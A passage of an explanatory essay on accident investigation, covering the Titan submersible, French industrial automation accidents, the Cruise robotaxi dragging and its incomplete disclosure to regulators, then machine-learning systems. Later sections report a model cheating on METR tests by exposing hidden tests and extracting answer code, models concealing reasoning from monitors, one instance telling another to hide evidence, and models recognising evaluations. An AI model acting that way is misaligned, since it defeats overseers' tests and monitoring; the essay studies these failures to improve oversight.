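The support ship lost contact with *Titan* at 10:47, and at the same moment a video camera on the ship recorded a thud through its hull. The ship's captain later said that OceanGate did not see this as an emergency. Its staff waited for *Titan* to surface, searched for it, and called the coastguard just before 19:00.

The staff had lost contact with *Titan* before. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists nine earlier dives, some with the first hull, on which the communication or tracking equipment had problems. *Titan* returned from all nine, but communication and tracking had not failed together on any of them, as they did on the last dive. If staff had compared that failure with the earlier ones, as in step 4, they would have found this difference within minutes.

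Nobody could have been saved, but if *Titan* had lost power and been caught in the wreckage, the wait before the call would have used eight hours of its 96-hour oxygen supply. The Canadian board concludes that a lost connection with a submersible should be treated as an emergency from the start, unless the ship has another quick way to find out what has happened.

### What accident reports can prove

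Investigations are most useful when they show how something happened. The NTSB examined a piece of *Titan*'s innermost layer and found the glue on it rubbed flat, with worn particles collected in the gaps. The layers must have been sliding against each other before the implosion. This is good evidence regardless of what anyone remembers about a bang.

Accident reports are much worse at showing how often things happen, because investigators choose cases by their outcome. In an invented example, 1,000 vessels are in service and 50 of them make an unexplained bang. Five of the 1,000 are later lost, including four that had banged. The accident reports would show that a bang preceded 80% of the losses. But the captain of a vessel that has just banged needs to know how many such vessels were lost, which is 4 out of 50, or 8%, compared with about 0.1% of the vessels that made no bang. At 8%, she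 should cancel the season under the earlier rule, although 46 of the 50 captains who did so would have lost $2 million unnecessarily. She could not calculate the 8% from accident reports, because nobody investigates the 46 vessels that banged and survived.

*Titan* made at least one other alarming noise, on a dive in July 2021, when Rush heard something like "a slap of the ruler on the table". The vessel made 11 more dives to or near the wreck before the bang, and the NTSB judged that its hull was still responding normally.

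Hindsight makes the later noise seem easier to interpret than it was. *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, refers to "clear signs of delamination" at the end of dive 80. The signs are clear to someone who knows that the layers had separated, but in July 2022 there was a bang, a burst on one graph and a plausible-sounding explanation. This does not excuse OceanGate, because its procedure should not have depended on the signs being clear. To reduce hindsight bias, an investigator can show the graphs from every dive, unlabelled and in random order, to an engineer who does not know the case, and ask which ones show damage.

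Successful rescues mostly go unrecorded. The public knows in detail how OceanGate retired its first hull largely because five people later died in the second. Few people would have heard of the Lion Air flight that landed safely if the same aircraft had not crashed the next day. A collection of accidents therefore includes many people who missed a warning and hardly any who acted on one, so a reader may conclude that people are worse at acting on warnings than they are.

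### 325 accidents in French industry

Larger collections of accidents reduce the influence of any one case, but the cases are still selected. The French Ministry of Ecology searched ARIA, its database of industrial accidents, for cases up to the end of 2012 that involved the "processing function" of automated systems. This meant the computers, programs and screens between the sensors and the valves, and the people who supervised them. Analysts kept 325 accidents that were recorded in enough detail to understand. In 275 of them the processing function had failed in some way, and in the other 50 investigators blamed a lack of automation.

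Hardware such as computers and circuit boards played a part in 49% of the 275 accidents, and screens and controls in 41%. The analysts left out accidents that involved only sensors or valves, where most dangerous malfunctions arise, so the 49% figure does not apply to automation failures in general.

Errors by the people monitoring the process were a more common direct cause than failed components. The ministry describes direct causes as the "visible symptoms" of an accident and attributes the monitoring errors mainly to underlying organisational problems. An analyst who looked only at direct causes would miss these problems and blame the operators.

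More than half of the accidents happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart. If plants spend a tenth of their time in such phases and half of their accidents occur then, an accident is nine times as likely in an hour of those phases as in an hour of normal operation. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the database does not record the operating hours needed to check it.

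The yearly number of these accidents roughly tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The ministry suggests that the spread of centralised control might explain the rise. If so, the risk at each automated plant may not have changed, or may even have fallen. Reporting may also have improved, and the ministry warns that it varies between industries, partly because inspectors watch some sites more closely. The 50 accidents blamed on missing automation are hard to compare with the 275, because the database does not record accidents that controllers prevented, for example by shutting a valve in time.

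## Applying these methods to systems built with machine learning

Programmers wrote the rules that MCAS and the Therac-25 followed, so investigators could later read those rules and find the mistake. In *machine learning*, developers adjust a program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A driving system can learn to recognise pedestrians from recordings of streets. A *language model* learns from existing text to write new text, including answers, computer programs and accounts of its own work. Nobody writes the rules that such a program ends up following, and even its developers can rarely work them out from the numbers.

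Suppose the pipeline company has a language model watch its petrol tank. Every ten minutes the model receives the gauge data and puts a sentence such as "Tank filling normally" on the operator's screen. The earlier steps apply to this report, some more easily than others.

| Step | What changes with machine learning |
|---|---|
| Ranking reports by margin | Little, but the list must include anything the model writes |
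| Tracing sources | The method stays the same; training data become a possible shared source |
| Combining channels | Models trained on similar data may make the same errors |
| Adding a separate stop | Nothing, as long as the model cannot alter the stop |
| Testing the monitors | Nothing for sensors and valves; a model used as a monitor needs many more test cases |
| Relying on people to notice | Harder, because a wrong sentence can read as well as a right one |
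| Judging the evidence before use | Much harder, for lack of a full specification |
| Acting on early warnings | Harder, because a slightly different input may not reproduce the fault |

The separate stop applies best to systems built with machine learning. The high-level float will shut the valve at 95% whatever the model has written, and its designers can set the dangerous level without knowing how the model works. The proof test also applies, because text on the screen can't change its result.

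### What gets harder

Developers can't specify what a pedestrian looks like in every light and posture the way an engineer can specify that a valve must close at 95%. They test with examples instead, and hope that these resemble what the system will encounter in use. They also lack the complete specification that a formal proof would need. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that training can make an unsafe output less likely but cannot rule it out. He would therefore expect the model to fail and focus scrutiny on the safeguards around it.

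A system's good behaviour on one kind of input is also weak evidence of how it will behave on another. Its performance can change after installation, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this "model drift" among the new difficulties for human supervisors. If the company retrains the model to correct the drift, the assessor has a new program to judge.

The third difficulty is that a language model can produce a well-formed statement that rests on no measurement or document, whereas the frozen gauge at least had a float. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers. Only about half of the legal rules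 the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. Scores for how relevant an answer seemed tended to fall as scores for correctness rose, so a reader could not use apparent relevance to judge whether an answer was correct.

When a model looks up the statute before answering, the reader can open the statute too. This helps, but Manrique and colleagues cite an American study in which commercial legal tools of this kind still answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time. In the control room, ordinary software should display the gauge value and the time it was measured beside the model's sentence, so that the operator does not depend on the model for either.

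### Cruise: a car that drove on with a woman beneath it

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and his Nissan threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no passengers or safety driver. It hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

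Cruise (2024) published the report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both documents and drew safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope. He advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the most favourable light.

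| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's software predicts crossing paths for the Nissan and the woman but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, the last moment at which braking could have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
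| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman replies that a computer braking immediately could have avoided it, and that for nearly two seconds before the Nissan struck her, the taxi had been tracking a pedestrian stranded in that car's path. He also objects that Exponent compares the taxi sometimes with a human driver and sometimes with an immature robot, which makes most of the taxi's behaviour look acceptable.

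Exponent traced the second movement, which nobody defends, to the software misclassifying a frontal collision as a side collision. As a result, the taxi pulled over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them.

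Exponent found no hardware or software fault, much as Ford's spokesperson found no defects in BlueCruise. Dekker and Woods's three words all fit the taxi: it was wrong about the collision, strong enough to move on that judgement, and silent in that it did not ask anyone first. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. The pause in which they could have objected lasted a twentieth of a second. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed supervision gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and creates an illusion of control.

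The ranking procedure would have put "side collision" near the top of the list, because if that classification is wrong and the taxi moves, the harm may be irreversible and nobody has time to step in. The taxi was also already in a safe state, standing still. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote staff after any collision. That would sometimes block a street, which Cruise had been heavily criticized for, but the harm from a traffic jam is reversible.

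A cruder signal ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the taxi. Without that signal, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Although the wheel sensors could not identify a person, they did not depend on the mistaken estimate of her position.

Before that evening, Cruise's vehicles had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the rule for failure-free testing, this record supports a claim of fewer than one such injury per about 1.7 million miles on similar roads. It provides almost no evidence about what the taxi would do after hitting a pedestrian, since none of those miles had tested that.

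### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues on the company's chat system that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the day's meetings with officials. Quinn Emanuel found that staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and left it to the officials to ask questions. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Staff did not point out the dragging to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or to the federal road safety regulator, and journalists saw a version of the video that left it out.

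Koopman adds that Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator also omitted the dragging, and that a senior lawyer and the head of communications had approved a draft that left it out. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

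Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. The executives were preoccupied with showing, correctly, that the Nissan had hit the woman first.

The vehicle's error and the company's failure to disclose it need different remedies. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, and better collision software might prevent another dragging, but it would not make a company report one. To learn about the dragging, regulators needed a source other than Cruise's staff. They could require a company to send them the complete recording automatically after any collision with a person.

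### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

The same question arises when a developer reports or a test indicates that a model has succeeded. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the "50% time horizon", is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

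The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

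| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

No way of scoring cheating is right, as a smaller invented example shows. A model attempts ten tasks, solves four, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the tester leaves those tasks out. Counting cheating as failure implies that the model could not have solved the three tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the model with tasks it did not legitimately solve. Leaving the tasks out makes the sample smaller, and METR lost several of its most informative long tasks that way. Undetected cheating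 would raise all three figures.

METR does not consider any of its estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied.

The word "passed" comes from a scoring program, just as the relief valve light at Three Mile Island reflected a command sent to the valve. But the model could access the scoring program. A jammed float can't affect the measuring tape used to check it, whereas a program that can run commands may be able to read or alter the check on it. The check therefore has to be somewhere the model can't access, and somebody has to examine how the model got its result as well as the score.

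METR disclosed limits on its independence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A supervisor can search these steps for signs of a plan to cheat. The steps are valuable evidence, but they are still the system's own report on itself.

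Developers have described the limits of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI reported the same year that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against this reasoning, because such training would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

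METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because any worse tendencies would then probably show up too. For the same reason, METR might worry more about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour. Like an alarm that never sounds, a monitor that flags little is ambiguous, since the model could have improved or learned to evade it. METR thinks that outsiders cannot tell which from pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

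### Can one model check another?

Nobody can read everything that thousands of running models produce, so developers often have a second model check the first. How much this helps depends on how often both models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that progress may not make errors more independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the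 two.

A panel of models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

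Here the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges provided as much evidence as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten other judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families or differently worded instructions did not remove the shared errors.

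Programs written by models also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same anti-missile specification. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from various combinations of model, software tool and programming language, and ran them on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

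Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times, and 68% of all possible groups never failed. But this threefold improvement was smaller than the students' programs' improvement of about seventeenfold. In the simple beta-factor model, it corresponds to a β of about a third, compared with 5 or 6% for the students' programs. A few poor programs may account for much of the average, so the figure is only a rough guide.

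A second model is therefore a partial check. It will catch many individual slips and costs little, but it should not count as an independent channel in any calculation. Agreement between two models is weak support for a claim that nobody has tested in another way. For the petrol tank, a second model reading the same gauge data would rely on the same float as the first and probably share much of its training data, while the tape relies on neither the float nor the training data.

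A monitor that reads a model's output can also receive instructions from the model, a problem that sludge and rust do not pose. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts by a model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Do accident lessons transfer?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI is not so new that safety methods must be developed from scratch. They hold that safety is a property of the whole system, including staff, incentives and procedures as well as the model. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so better benchmark scores do not make a system safe. They also argue that before most famous disasters, people knew about the hazard but organisations failed to act.

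Dobbe draws a similar conclusion from Leveson's work. Any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and an adequate model of how it behaves. Cruise's taxi could move but had not located the woman. Dobbe's own example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities who used a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A proper right of appeal would have protected many of them whatever the system's error rate, and work on the model alone would not have provided that right.

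Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers whom Kroll and colleagues criticise, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get a dangerously capable AI right on the "first critical try", because a failure at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. By contrast, Boeing corrected MCAS after two crashes, and Leveson and Turner could study the Therac-25 because six overdoses had left records and survivors.

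Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future AI, especially where these distract from systems in use now, but this is an argument about priorities and does not answer Yudkowsky's point. A better reply from their field is that safety engineering does not have to wait for accidents. Engineers use STPA to look for unsafe commands before anyone builds the system, and Dobbe starts from states that the system must never enter. Engineers can also learn from near misses, which matters where the first real failure might leave no chance to correct it. NORAD and SAC changed their equipment and instructions after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which hurt nobody.

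Yudkowsky's side can answer that a near miss teaches something only if the later failure resembles it. The faulty chip at NORAD did not respond to the officers watching it, but a capable model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. A hazard analysis would also miss any route to harm that the analysts did not think of, and a system more capable than the analysts could find one.

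This answer is persuasive if dangerous capability appears suddenly, or if models learn to hide their faults before anyone has understood them, but weaker if failures grow in stages and stay visible. Some failures have been visible so far, as METR's account of the cheating shows, and engineers can work on each of these while the damage is still small. The accident record cannot show whether failures will continue to be visible, because none of its cases involved a system that could recognise when people were testing it.
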